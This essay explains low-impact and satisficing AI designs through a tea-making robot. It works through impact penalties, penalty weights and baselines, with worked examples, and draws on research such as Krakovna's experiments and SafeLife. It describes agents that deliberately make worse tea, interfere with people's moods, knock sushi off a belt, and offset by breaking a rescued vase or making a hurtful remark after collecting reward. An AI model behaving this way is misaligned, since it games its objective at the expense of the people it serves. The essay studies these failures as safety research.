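# Satisficing and minimal-effect goals for AI: why a tea-making agent might make tasteless tea

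## The tea example and the ideas it rests on

A minimal-effect agent is an AI that completes its task while changing as little else as possible. Researchers have worked on such designs since the 1990s, often under the name "low-impact agents", hoping to get useful work out of a machine without first having to tell it everything people value. An awkward consequence is that such an agent, asked to make tea, might make it tasteless.

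A person who is feeling a bit glum asks a household robot for tea. The robot's designers worried about broken crockery and flooded kitchens, so they built it to lose points for every change it makes to the world beyond the tea itself. The person's mood is part of that world, so the robot would lose points if a good cup of tea cheered them up. A tasteless cup earns the same credit for the task, since the person only asked for a cup of tea, and it leaves them about as glum as before. The robot therefore makes tasteless tea, not because it has malfunctioned, but because it loses fewer points that way.

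### The parts of the design

The points stand for what the technical literature calls utility or reward, a number that is higher for outcomes that are better under the designer's specification. Robert Miles, a science communicator who makes videos about AI safety, gives a very simple example in the Clearer Thinking interview *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021). The score is one if there is a cup of tea on his desk and zero otherwise. A maximiser is an agent that predicts the score for each course of action open to it and takes the one with the highest expected score. Miles concedes that nothing real behaves exactly this way, but a good deal of thinking about AI systems relies on this simplification.

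A satisficer accepts any option whose expected score reaches a set threshold and, as *The SatisfIA project* describes it, then stops searching for further increases. The same group's project outline, *AISC project SatisfIA AI that satisfies without overdoing it*, illustrates a "good enough" goal with an AI butler. The butler's owner asks for 100 to 150 ml of tea at 70 to 80°C, within ten minutes, for at most a dollar's worth of resources, with at least a 95% chance of success. Tea brewed for two seconds would meet this request, because none of the conditions concerns flavour.

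Satisficing and minimal effect are separate ideas that are often combined. Satisficing sets a "good enough" target, which limits how hard the agent works at the task, while a minimal-effect design limits what the agent does to everything else. In a tea robot with both, tasteless tea is good enough to meet the target, and the penalty for changing things leads the robot to prefer it to better tea.

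Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, describes a side effect as a disruption of the environment that the agent's objective does not require. Her example is a robot that carries boxes and breaks a vase it could easily have gone around. The test is whether the objective requires the change, so the definition includes welcome changes as well as unwelcome ones, even though "disruption" suggests harm. If a tea-making agent's objective does not require flavour, the agent could therefore avoid a side effect by leaving the flavour out.

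The tea drinker's pleasure is an unusual sort of side effect. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith point out in *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* that most of the research has dealt with physical side effects, and they extend the notion to unintended changes in what people know or believe. Satisfaction is neither knowledge nor belief, but an agent whose world model is good enough to track people's beliefs could presumably track their moods as well.

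To discourage side effects, the designer subtracts from the score an impact penalty that grows with the amount of change the agent causes. This requires a way to measure change, which TurnTrout calls an impact measure in *Worrying about the Vase*, and something to measure the change from. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, break the problem into a default world for comparison, a measure of how far the actual world departs from it, and a model that predicts what an action will do. The default world, or baseline, might be the kitchen as the robot found it or the kitchen as it would have been if the robot had done nothing. These can differ a lot if someone else is cooking.

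### Why anyone would want such an agent

A penalty on change can spoil the tea, but it can also discourage an agent from doing damage that its reward doesn't account for. The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in which Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because the direct route is quicker and the vase doesn't affect its reward.

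The designer can penalise the agent for breaking vases. But the agent could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and the designer would have to think of every such harm in advance. Miles doubts that anyone could list them all. If the designer protects the twenty things that matter most to them, the agent could still damage the twenty-first. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli similarly write in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that rewarding an agent for making a widget may be easy, but penalising the many bad things it might do along the way is hard.

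A maximiser will sacrifice the things missing from the list, which is worse than merely neglecting them. An objective that covers one aspect of the world in effect gives no weight to the others, so, as Amodei and colleagues argue, the agent may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage on its task. Miles explains that money, time, matter and energy are all limited, so an agent can nearly always get a little more of one thing by giving up some of another, and a more capable agent finds more of these trade-offs.

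Even a task with a natural end may not be safe from this. In the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, the apprentice enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, the brooms multiply, and they keep pouring long after the cauldron has overflowed. A maximiser could behave the same way, even though a cauldron can't be more than full. Suppose the agent scores one for a full cauldron and zero for anything less, and can never be completely sure that the cauldron is full. Another bucket that raises the probability of a full cauldron from 99% to 99.9% still raises the expected score, and the flooded floor doesn't lower it. A minimal-effect agent would have a reason to stop, because the flood and the extra brooms are changes that filling a cauldron doesn't require.

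The penalty falls on change in general, though people object to harm, partly because harm is difficult to define. A designer who could define it could penalize it directly. The other reason is that Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be negative on average, because they push the world away from a status quo that may reflect what people prefer. Miles similarly argues that most things around us are roughly how they are because we set them up that way, so a random change is more likely to hurt than to help.

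This argument seems right for vases but is much weaker for tea. It concerns random or incidental changes, and the pleasure a person takes in a cup of tea is neither, because it is the reason for the order. A penalty that treats all change alike applies a claim about the average change to this pleasure, where the claim doesn't hold.

### From planning constraints to impact penalties

The concern is older than current machine learning. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how a planning program (software that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal) could obey something like Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot must not injure a human being. In one of their examples, a construction robot repairs a pothole but leaves the steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In another, a software agent told to bring disk use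 below 90% deletes irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up.

Their remedy was a pair of constraints. "Dont-disturb" takes a logical sentence and forbids any action that would make the sentence false where it was true when the agent received its command. "Restore" lets the agent open a drawer or uncompress a file along the way, as long as it has put things back by the end of the plan. Dont-disturb takes priority over an order, and an order takes priority over restore. An agent should therefore refuse to free disk space if it can do so only by deleting protected files, but it should carry out an order even if the only way to do so leaves one file uncompressed.

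Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it checks each of the action's effects against each dont-disturb constraint. If it finds a conflict, it has four ways out:

- Disavow: the effect was already true at the start, so the action does no new damage.
- Confront: the effect occurs only under some condition, so the planner adds a subgoal that keeps the condition from holding.
- Evade: the planner arranges matters so that the constraint survives the action, for instance by copying a file to tape before deleting it.
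- Refuse: the planner drops the action and looks for another.

Weld and Etzioni's planner could make tasteless tea, though they don't discuss tea themselves. They allow a constraint that forbids the agent from making a property either true or false. Suppose a designer applies this constraint to "the person is satisfied". Serving tea has the conditional effect of making the person satisfied if the tea tastes good, which violates the constraint. The planner can confront the violation by adding the subgoal that the tea must not taste good.

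In this framework, though, somebody has to write down the constraint on satisfaction, and it's hard to imagine a designer doing so on purpose. The protected items form an explicit list, which a person can read and correct, but the list will have gaps, as in the vase example. A general penalty on change closes those gaps, but it can also constrain satisfaction without anyone having chosen that.

Weld and Etzioni also called their method "a satisficing approach", so both ideas in the later debate appear in the same paper. Their agent accepts any plan that achieves the goal and respects the constraints. They chose this mostly for computational reasons, because an agent with a utility function has to look for the best plan and in the worst case must examine all of them. They also assumed that the agent knows the initial state completely, that its actions have fully predictable effects and that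 nobody else changes anything. The last assumption let them avoid the question of what the agent should do about changes that other people make, which later designs had to address.

In the 2010s, researchers tried to replace the hand-written list with a general notion of low impact. Naiff and Goel connect this work to a challenge from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, to have an AI place two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. The AI would need great capability to copy a strawberry and would have to keep its impact low while doing so. Armstrong and Levinstein's "Low Impact Artificial Intelligences", which Garriga Alonso (2018) dates to 2017 in *Approaches to avoiding negative side effects*, is part of this work. One proposal that Naiff and Goel review compares the actual world with one in which nobody ever switched the AI on, across billions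 of measurable features such as the air pressure in Dhaka. Its appeal is that no one has to decide in advance which features to protect.

Amodei and colleagues acknowledge in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that people had already discussed "low impact agents" informally. They added a setting in which people could run experiments. They treated side effects as one of five research problems for machine learning, focusing particularly on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward by trial and error. In its announcement of the paper, *Bringing Precision to AI Safety* (2016), Google criticized earlier discussion of AI risk as mostly hypothetical and speculative, and described the five problems as minor at the time but important for future systems.

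Amodei and colleagues suggested that a designer could penalise change to the environment directly, give the agent a limited impact budget, or have it learn from many different tasks which effects to avoid. But they noted that avoiding side effects is only a stand-in for avoiding harm to others, and that "if everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it", which applies to good tea.

### Where the tea comes from

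Miles often uses a tea-making robot as an example. On the YouTube channel Computerphile, he has used it to explain why an agent might resist a stop button. In a Computerphile video about the 2016 paper, he uses the task of getting tea without running over a baby to illustrate the general problem of side effects. The tea in that video's subtitles, which are available on VoiceTube, is ordinary rather than tasteless.

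The spoiled version comes up in the 2021 interview, where Miles imagines asking for a cup of tea without mentioning that he is thirsty, wants some caffeine and feels a little cold. An agent that minimises its side effects will try to bring him the tea while keeping his hydration, caffeine level and state of mind as close as possible to what they would have been had it done nothing. It would score best if he had his tea but was still thirsty, under-caffeinated and cold. Spencer Greenberg, the host, seems to have described this as the least satisfying tea possible, and Miles accepted that description.

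Miles describes the mechanism but never mentions taste, so the tasteless cup is best treated as an illustration of it. It is the milder of the two examples, because tasteless tea can still warm and hydrate the drinker and lacks only the enjoyment.

Miles describes the mechanism without calculating anything, which leaves open whether the robot would make tasteless tea. The penalty might be too small to outweigh the robot's gain from making tea properly, or so large that the robot makes no tea at all. If the robot would make tasteless tea, that must depend on the designer's choices, such as the baseline and which changes count, and it matters which choices are responsible. The obvious fix is to exempt the effects the person wants, but Miles objects that telling good side effects from bad ones takes an understanding of human values. If he is right, the designer can get good tea only by supplying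 the knowledge that the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

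## How a penalty on change leads to tasteless tea

The robot makes tasteless tea only if good tea costs it more in penalties than it earns on the task. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the general form of the score:

U = u − μR

Here u is an ordinary utility function for the task, such as filtering spam, and R is the impact penalty. The number μ sets how much low impact matters relative to the task, and U is the total the AI tries to maximize. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) uses the same formula with λ in place of μ, U = u − λR.

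Armstrong and Levinstein want u to be bounded, meaning it has a maximum, and a score near that maximum to be fairly easy to reach. Without a maximum, the AI could accept a huge penalty for an even larger gain on the task. If it earns a point for every paperclip, for example, enough paperclips could outweigh the penalty for turning a city into factories.

Capping the task reward prevents this. Suppose the task is worth at most one point and doing nothing scores zero. The AI will never choose an action whose penalty, λR, is greater than one, because it would do better by doing nothing. So it never knowingly causes more than 1/λ units of change. R has no maximum, so more damage always increases the penalty.

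### A worked example

Suppose the robot can make tea of any quality q, from 0 for tasteless to 1 for excellent. The following numbers are only illustrative:

- The person's satisfaction is 2 without tea and 2 + 6q with it. Tasteless tea leaves it at 2, and excellent tea raises it to 8.
- The task score is 0 without tea and 0.5 + 0.5q with it. The robot earns half a point for any cup of tea and up to another half for quality.
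- Boiling the water and using a cup count as 2 units of other change, however good the tea is.

The baseline is the world in which the robot does nothing, so the person's satisfaction stays at 2. Tea of quality q moves satisfaction 6q units away from this, and the water and the cup add 2 more, so R = 2 + 6q. If the robot makes no tea, then R = 0. This gives:

U(tea) = 0.5 + 0.5q − λ(2 + 6q) = (0.5 − 2λ) + (0.5 − 6λ)q

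U(no tea) = 0

Quality affects the score only through the last term, (0.5 − 6λ)q. When λ is below 1/12 (about 0.083), the bracket is positive, so better tea scores higher and the robot makes the best tea it can. Excellent tea scores 1 − 8λ, which is above zero for all these values of λ, so the robot also prefers making it to making no tea.

When λ is above 1/12, the bracket is negative and every improvement in the tea lowers the score, so the robot sets q to 0. The resulting tasteless tea scores 0.5 − 2λ, which is better than doing nothing as long as λ is below 1/4. Above 1/4, even tasteless tea scores worse than doing nothing, so the robot makes no tea.

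| λ | Excellent tea | Tasteless tea | No tea | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | Makes excellent tea |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | Makes tasteless tea |
| 0.3 | −1.4 | −0.1 | 0 | Makes no tea |

At λ = 0.1, excellent tea still scores higher than no tea, so the robot would make it if the only alternative were to do nothing. But leaving out the flavour loses 0.5 points of task score and avoids 0.6 points of penalty, so tasteless tea scores 0.1 points higher than excellent tea.

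The two thresholds arise because the agent loses λ points for each unit of change. A bare cup of tea earns 0.5 points for 2 units of change, or a quarter of a point per unit. Flavour earns another 0.5 points but takes 6 more units, so it earns only a twelfth of a point per unit. As λ rises, the penalty outweighs the gain from flavour well before it outweighs the gain from the cup.

Because both the task score and the penalty rise linearly with quality, the robot in this model never makes mediocre tea. If early improvements in quality raised the task score more than later ones, the robot could choose an intermediate quality. For example, with a task score of 0.5 + 0.5√q and λ = 0.1, the best choice is a quality of about 0.17. The tea would get gradually worse as λ rose, instead of switching from excellent to tasteless at a single value of λ.

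A simpler task score makes the problem worse. Suppose the robot earns one point if it has delivered a cup of tea and zero otherwise, as in Miles's simplest version of the task. Its score for tea is then:

U(tea) = 1 − λ(2 + 6q)

Quality now affects the score only through the penalty. Tasteless tea scores 6λ more than excellent tea, so the robot makes tasteless tea at any positive λ. Even at λ = 0.01, tasteless tea scores 0.98 and excellent tea scores 0.92. If λ is zero, all cups score the same, so no weight makes the robot prefer good tea. The AI butler's tea request in *SatisfIA* has the same weakness, because flavour isn't rewarded there either.

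### What the result depends on

Four things have to be true for the robot to make tasteless tea. The penalty must count the person's satisfaction, it must count gains as well as losses, the task score must give too little credit for quality, and the robot must be able to predict and control how the tea tastes. (The choice of baseline matters too, since the person might have had good tea without the robot.)

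If the penalty ignores satisfaction, every cup counts as the same 2 units of change. The robot then makes excellent tea for any λ below 1/2 and no tea for any λ above that. No value of λ makes it prefer tasteless tea.

It may be hard to leave satisfaction out of the penalty completely, though. A person who enjoys their tea finishes the cup, says something nice about it and perhaps asks for another. A penalty on any of these effects would also give the robot a reason to spoil the tea. Armstrong and Levinstein propose a list of billions of features, and some of them would probably reflect a person's good mood even if nobody chose them for that purpose.

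The tea also improves if the penalty counts only losses. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes penalties on every change in value from penalties on decreases alone. In the tea model, a penalty on decreases would not count a rise in satisfaction from 2 to 8, so the result would be the same as if the penalty ignored satisfaction. Armstrong and Levinstein mention "a loss of happiness" as something a designer might forbid in a hand-written list of safety rules. That rule covers only decreases in happiness, whereas a general penalty on change would also cover increases.

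In the model, giving more credit for quality fixes the problem. At λ = 0.1, the robot makes excellent tea if quality is worth more than 0.6 points instead of 0.5. Tasteless tea would lose at every value of λ only if quality were worth more than 1.5 points, three times as much as the cup. The robot would then switch directly from excellent tea to no tea as λ rose.

But this assumes that the designer knows what the person wants from the tea and can assign a reward to it. Lindner and colleagues point out that the consequences of a task are often the reason for doing it, and that nobody can assign a reward to every consequence unless the task is simple. Consequences without an assigned reward earn zero, but the penalty still counts them. They use this to explain offsetting, in which an agent undoes the results of its task after collecting the reward, but it also explains the tasteless tea. *Low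 impact* gives a similar example in which people tell an AI to paint all cars pink. They want to be able to notice the new colour and enjoy whatever benefit led them to request it, but they ask only for the paint.

A designer who remembers to include flavour in the task score could still forget warmth or caffeine. As with flavour before, the agent would then get no credit for providing whatever was forgotten, but would incur the full penalty for it.

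The outcome also depends on what the robot can make. Suppose it uses a machine that makes only excellent tea. It must then choose between excellent tea and none, and it makes the tea whenever λ is below 1/8. At λ = 0.1, the person gets a better drink from this robot than from one that can vary the quality. At λ = 0.2, they get nothing from this robot, while the other would still bring them a warm drink.

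Now suppose the robot can judge the quality of tea but can't predict how it affects people's moods. Because it expects satisfaction to be 5 after any cup, good or bad, the penalty is the same for every cup. Higher quality then only raises the score, so the robot makes excellent tea for any λ below 1/5.

The same effect appears in the general theory. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if an AI has trouble predicting some feature of the world, the probabilities it assigns to that feature with and without its own involvement tend to be closer, so it measures less impact. They consider this helpful because it separates small accidental effects from the large deliberate ones they want to prevent. But the pleasure of a cup of tea is intended and easy to predict. People usually order something because they have a good idea of what it will do for them, so the wanted effects of a task may be among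 the easiest for an agent to foresee and the most likely to be penalised.

Lindner and colleagues similarly expect that, under an impact penalty, agents that predict consequences in detail will be more likely to do nothing. They don't recommend making agents worse at prediction, because agents also need it to avoid harmful side effects. For example, a robot that can't predict when someone will smile probably can't predict when they will feel insulted. If they are right, the tea problem should get worse as robots get better at prediction, unless the penalty also improves.

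### In what sense the bad tea is deliberate

The robot makes bad tea deliberately in the sense that it can make good tea, compares the two options and picks bad tea because it scores higher. A chess program sacrifices its queen deliberately in the same sense. The robot doesn't need to have feelings about the person or know that its designer would be disappointed.

In the model, the tea is tasteless because of the penalty, not because the robot is incompetent. Lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.05 is enough to get excellent tea from the same robot in the same kitchen, which wouldn't work if the robot didn't know how long to brew it. More skill at maximising the score wouldn't help either, because tasteless tea scores highest at λ = 0.1. Lindner and colleagues similarly define the side effects they study as those that would still occur if an oracle gave the designer the best possible policy for the specified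 reward. They exclude side effects that come from the learning algorithm, such as the accidents of a robot that is still practising.

A malicious robot would also behave differently. It would presumably serve something revolting, which would leave the person less satisfied than if they had had no tea. If a disgusting cup lowered satisfaction from 2 to 0, the robot in the model would lose points for the 2 units of change, just as it does for a rise from 2 to 4. Once λ is high enough, the tea that scores best is tea that leaves the person's satisfaction unchanged.

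Amodei and colleagues define accidents in machine learning as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. Tasteless tea is a mild example because the designer never intended the score to favour it, even though the robot selected it on purpose.

### Choosing the penalty weight

If the penalty's weight, λ, is too small, the penalty may not prevent harmful side effects, and if it is too large, the penalty also restricts the effects that the task needs. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with the vase in the robot's path and an omelette, which no agent can make without breaking eggs. A good weight makes the penalty larger than the small gain from taking the shortcut through the vase, but smaller than the large reward for the omelette. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a strict rule because a rule against making the starting state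 unreachable would forbid the omelette however large its reward.

A vegan version of the omelette example has become a standard test case for impact penalties. An agent with the task of making white bread from wheat can either grind the wheat, which is irreversible, or do nothing. It should grind the wheat, or perhaps ask someone first, because an agent that refuses every irreversible change would be useless for most tasks. Agents with the usual impact penalties can pass this test, but only if the designer hasn't set the penalty's weight too high.

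The tea robot passes an equivalent test at λ = 0.1. It boils the water, uses up some tea leaves and delivers a cup. The bread test offers only two options, so it can detect an agent that does nothing, but it can't detect one that does the task badly on purpose. To detect an agent that would make tasteless tea, the test would need a third option, such as grinding the wheat and baking bread that nobody enjoys.

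The vase and the eggs also show why this approach has trouble with flavour. Balancing reward against the penalty works in their case because breaking the eggs brings a lot of reward and breaking the vase brings little. Flavour brings little reward for the amount of change it causes, so under the penalty it is closer to breaking the vase than the eggs.

A weight can still give both good tea and safety. Suppose that breaking a vase saves the robot a little time, worth 0.01 points, and counts as 5 units of change. Any λ above 0.002 protects the vase, and any λ below 1/12 gives excellent tea, so the designer has a wide range to choose from. Choosing a weight is harder when a harm would earn the robot a lot, or when the designer can't estimate how much it would earn. To be sure of ruling out such harms, the designer has to rely on the limit of 1/λ units of change.

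Suppose the designer wants to rule out a kitchen flood, whatever the robot might gain by it. If the flood counts as 100 units of change, any λ above 0.01 is enough, and the tea can still be excellent. If it counts as only 10 units, λ must be above 0.1, and the tea will be tasteless. The designer can have both good tea and a guarantee against the flood only if the flood counts as more than 12 units.

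A measure that tracks many physical features would probably register a flood as far larger than that. Harm to the person's mood is more of a problem, because a remark that lowered their satisfaction from 2 to 0 would count as 2 units, less than the 6 units for the pleasure of excellent tea. To guarantee that the robot avoids every 2-unit change, λ would have to be above 1/2, and at that level the robot does nothing.

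The designer might try to find the weight by experiment. Armstrong and Levinstein discuss starting with a weight so large that the AI does nothing, then lowering it until it does something useful. In the tea model, the robot would make no tea until λ fell below 1/4, and the first cup would be tasteless. A cautious designer might well stop there, since the robot would now be doing its task. Good tea would require cutting λ by another two-thirds, which would raise the limit on the robot's total change from 4 units to 12.

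Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this procedure is safe. A designer doesn't know the right weight in advance, and so doesn't know how large the steps should be. The designer could take a million steps through weights at which the AI does nothing, then skip the safe range and land on a dangerous weight. Armstrong and Levinstein also think there may be no safe range. If people can tell that the AI has acted, the news alone might affect economic policy or the future of AI development, and the AI would have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact. This seems a more serious worry for the powerful AI they have in mind than for a household robot.

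Overman and Bayati (2026) show in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that, under mild conditions, an agent with a score of this form always takes the baseline action once the weight exceeds some value. They propose adjusting the weight automatically during use.

The right weight also depends on the units. If the designer measured the same satisfaction on a scale with ten times as many points, excellent tea would add 60 units of change instead of 6. The robot would then stop making good tea at λ = 1/120 instead of 1/12, but would still make tasteless tea up to 1/4. Lindner and colleagues note that λ generally has to convert the penalty into the same units as the reward.

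*Focused Skill Discovery* (2025), which trains agents to control chosen variables while leaving others alone, addresses part of this problem by dividing the weight on each variable by the range of values it can take. A scale with more points then no longer brings a larger penalty. The researchers still had to choose the overall strength of the penalty, which they set to 10 for two of their algorithms and 2 for a third.

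Lindner and colleagues quote a suggestion by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli that λ can loosely express how far the designer thinks the specified reward might be wrong. A designer who suspected that the reward was missing something would therefore raise λ. This would help if the reward left out vases, because a higher λ protects them, but it would make the tea worse if the reward gave too little weight to flavour.

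Sometimes no value of λ solves the problem. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and earns reward for its production rate, with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. Some possible reactions produce harmless waste such as oxygen, and others produce poisons. The AI favours reactions that produce little waste for their output, even if most of that waste is toxic. A high λ makes the AI shut the plant down, and a lower one risks releasing poison, because λ scales the penalty on all waste equally, whether or not it is toxic. The robot that earns its point just for delivering a cup has the same problem. Lowering λ reduces the penalty on both good and tasteless tea, but tasteless tea still scores higher until λ reaches zero.

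## What the change is measured against

The robot's penalty is the amount of change from a baseline, multiplied by the penalty weight. So far, the tea model has used only one baseline, the world in which the robot does nothing. Researchers have studied two others, and the choice of baseline affects both how the robot brews the tea and what it does afterwards.

Let s₀ be the state of the world when the agent starts, sₜ its state t steps later and bₜ the baseline at that step. The agent loses λ·d(sₜ, bₜ), where d measures the difference between two states. Krakovna and colleagues define the three baselines like this:

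- Starting-state baseline: bₜ is always s₀, the world as it was when the agent began.
- Inaction baseline: bₜ is the state the world would have reached by step t if the agent had done nothing from the start.
- Stepwise inaction baseline: bₜ is the state the world would have reached if the agent had acted as it did up to step t − 1 and then done nothing for one step.

The starting-state and inaction baselines are identical if only the agent ever changes anything in the room, but they differ once other people are there.

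### The world as it was at the start

Suppose the person's satisfaction is 4 before they ask for tea. It still falls to 2 if no tea comes and becomes 2 + 6q with tea of quality q, and the water and the cup still count as 2 units. With the starting-state baseline, the scores are:

U(tea) = 0.5 + 0.5q − λ(2 + |6q − 2|)

U(no tea) = −2λ

Up to a quality of 1/3, better tea earns the robot more credit and brings the person's mood closer to 4, so the robot always makes tea at least that good. Above 1/3, better tea moves the mood away from 4, and the extra penalty outweighs the extra credit if λ is above 1/12. The robot then makes tea of quality 1/3, which leaves the person exactly as content as they were before they asked. However large λ is, the robot still makes tea, because the disappointment of getting none also counts as 2 units of change.

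Poor tea is better than tasteless tea, but the person gets it only because their mood happened to be 4 when the robot started. If their mood had been 2, the tea would be tasteless at the same weights as before.

The robot would also counteract the effects of what other people do. Suppose a friend phones with good news that raises the person's satisfaction by 2, with or without tea. Tasteless tea now keeps satisfaction at 4, so the robot has a reason to make it. If the news raised satisfaction by 4, even tasteless tea would leave it at 6, and the robot could lower its penalty by serving something unpleasant or by not putting the call through.

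Researchers call it interference when an agent prevents changes made by people or nature because the penalty counts those changes too. Krakovna and colleagues built a simulated sushi restaurant to test for it. A conveyor belt moves a dish of sushi one square after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as fast whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. Once the sushi is eaten, the starting state can't be restored, so an agent penalized for irreversible departures from that state has a reason to knock the sushi off the belt before the person can eat it.

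For these experiments, Krakovna and colleagues used Q-learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error how much each action is worth in each situation. They combined each baseline with several measures of change and trained agents for 10,000 episodes. A performance score, hidden from the agent, was 1 for the behaviour the designers wanted and 0 for the behaviour they didn't. For each combination, the researchers tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that performed best, so a score of 0 suggests that no weight they tried prevented the bad behaviour.

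In the sushi restaurant, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, since it had no particular reason to touch the dish. Agents with the inaction or stepwise inaction baseline scored close to 1. Agents with the starting-state baseline scored 0 under two of the three measures of change. They avoided interference under the third only because it measures whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. The moving belt makes that impossible whatever the agent does, so the penalty was always at its maximum and taking the sushi couldn't reduce it.

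A more striking failure occurred in the richer environment of *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), which adapts Conway's Game of Life. The game is played on a grid of living and dead cells, and the number of living neighbours decides whether a cell lives at the next step. In SafeLife, an agent moves around the grid, adding and removing cells. Depending on the level, it earns points for building patterns in marked squares or for removing red cells. Green patterns don't affect the reward, but the agent can easily wreck them. Some levels also contain "spawners", which keep producing yellow cells at random.

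Wainwright and Eckersley charged the agent λ for every cell that differed from its starting value, apart from the agent's own cell and its goals. They chose this penalty partly because it doesn't require a simulation of what would have happened otherwise, and they didn't expect it to work well in changing surroundings. These are the average results for the removal task with spawners, over 100 levels played ten times each:

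| λ | Share of task completed | Damage to green patterns | Damage to yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The yellow patterns change so much on their own that the damage measure is about 0.1 even if the agent never touches them. The agent with no penalty did them no measurable harm, but a penalty meant to prevent damage raised the measure to about 0.9, because the penalized agents destroyed newly grown cells to bring the board back towards its starting state. At λ = 1.5 the yellow patterns were safe again, but only because the agent had almost stopped doing anything useful.

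The penalty did help in removal levels without spawners, where nothing moved by itself. At λ = 1.0, damage to green patterns fell from 0.27 to 0.19, and the agent still completed 70% of its task, down from 76%. Even with spawners, the sharp rise in yellow damage appeared only in the removal task. In the building task, yellow damage stayed at about 0.1 until λ reached 1.5, when it rose to 0.27. Perhaps learning to clear away red cells makes it easier for an agent to clear away yellow ones.

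*SafeLife 1.0* tested one crude penalty, and later work did better on the same kind of level. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner and colleagues compared each action with doing nothing at that step. In the building task with spawners, their agent earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects of an agent with no penalty. An agent with a starting-state penalty usually earned no reward there and wandered erratically. The improvement can't all be credited to the baseline, because Turner and colleagues also measured change differently, by its effect on the agent's ability to pursue another goal. In some levels without spawners, the starting-state penalty still caused less damage than their method, though it earned less reward.

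### The world in which the agent never acted

The inaction baseline avoids these problems. The friend phones, the person eats the sushi and the spawners produce yellow cells whether or not the agent acts, so none of these events count as the agent's effects.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a precise test for whether an agent has an incentive to interfere. The test removes the reward for the task, leaving only the side-effect term. The agent has an incentive to interfere if any course of action then scores better than the default, which here is doing nothing.

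The tea robot with a starting-state baseline fails this test. Doing nothing scores −2λ, because the person's satisfaction falls from 4 to 2. If a kind word counts as 1 unit of change and brings satisfaction back to 4, saying it scores −λ, so the robot would say it even without a task. Interference fails the test whether it is kind or cruel. With the inaction baseline, doing nothing scores zero, and no action can score higher.

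Krakovna and colleagues also tested the sushi restaurant again, this time rewarding agents for staying able to do possible later tasks. Without a baseline, the agent took the sushi in every episode. With a baseline, which limited credit to tasks that would also have been achievable had the agent done nothing, it never took the sushi. When a neural network estimated these rewards, the agent interfered 0.64 times per episode without a baseline and 0.05 times with one.

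Krakovna and colleagues prove that their method avoids interference only where every action has a fixed result. Suppose a person walks into a room and, one time in ten, knocks over a vase. The robot should leave the person alone when that is going to happen, and it should avoid breaking the vase itself the other nine times. It therefore needs to know what would have happened on this particular occasion, not just the average over all occasions. They find it unclear how a robot could know this outside a simulation. A tea robot would have the same trouble working out what mood the person would have been in that afternoon.

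Even with a perfect estimate, the robot has a strange target. The person's satisfaction starts at 4 and would fall to 2 if the robot did nothing, so the robot aims for the mood of someone whose request it has ignored. Tasteless tea leaves the person less content than before they asked, but the penalty records no change in their satisfaction. The 2020 paper defends this baseline by arguing that an agent doesn't cause the bad outcomes of the default. This seems right for the sushi, which the person eats regardless, but less convincing for the tea, because the robot's inaction disappoints the person.

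The result depends on what "doing nothing" means. Krakovna and colleagues (in both papers) use an agent that is present but takes no action, whereas Armstrong and Levinstein imagine a world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. With no robot to ask, the person might make their own tea. Suppose their tea has a quality of 2/3 and uses the same water and the same sort of cup. It would bring their satisfaction to 6, so for any λ above 1/12 the robot would also make tea of quality 2/3, with no penalty. The person would get decent tea because they could have made it themselves, and the same robot would make worse tea for someone who couldn't.

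The inaction baseline can also cause problems after the agent finishes its task. In another environment built by Krakovna and colleagues, a vase on a conveyor belt will fall off the end and break unless the agent removes it. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so a safe vase counts as a deviation from the baseline for as long as it stays safe. The agent can remove this deviation by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to break, which is an example of offsetting.

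In the experiments, every agent with the stepwise inaction or starting-state baseline left the rescued vase alone. The inaction baseline led to offsetting under most measures of change, and several agents scored 0. The clear exceptions were measures that penalised only irreversible losses. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so these measures didn't penalise the rescue and gave the agent no reason to undo it.

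Now give the tea robot the same opportunity. Suppose the penalty applies only to the final state of the world, and the robot can make a hurtful remark that returns the person's satisfaction to 2 and adds 1 unit of change. At λ = 0.1, the robot could:

- make excellent tea and then spoil the person's mood, which scores 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.7
- make tasteless tea, which scores 0.5 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.3
- make excellent tea and leave the person happy, which scores 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.2

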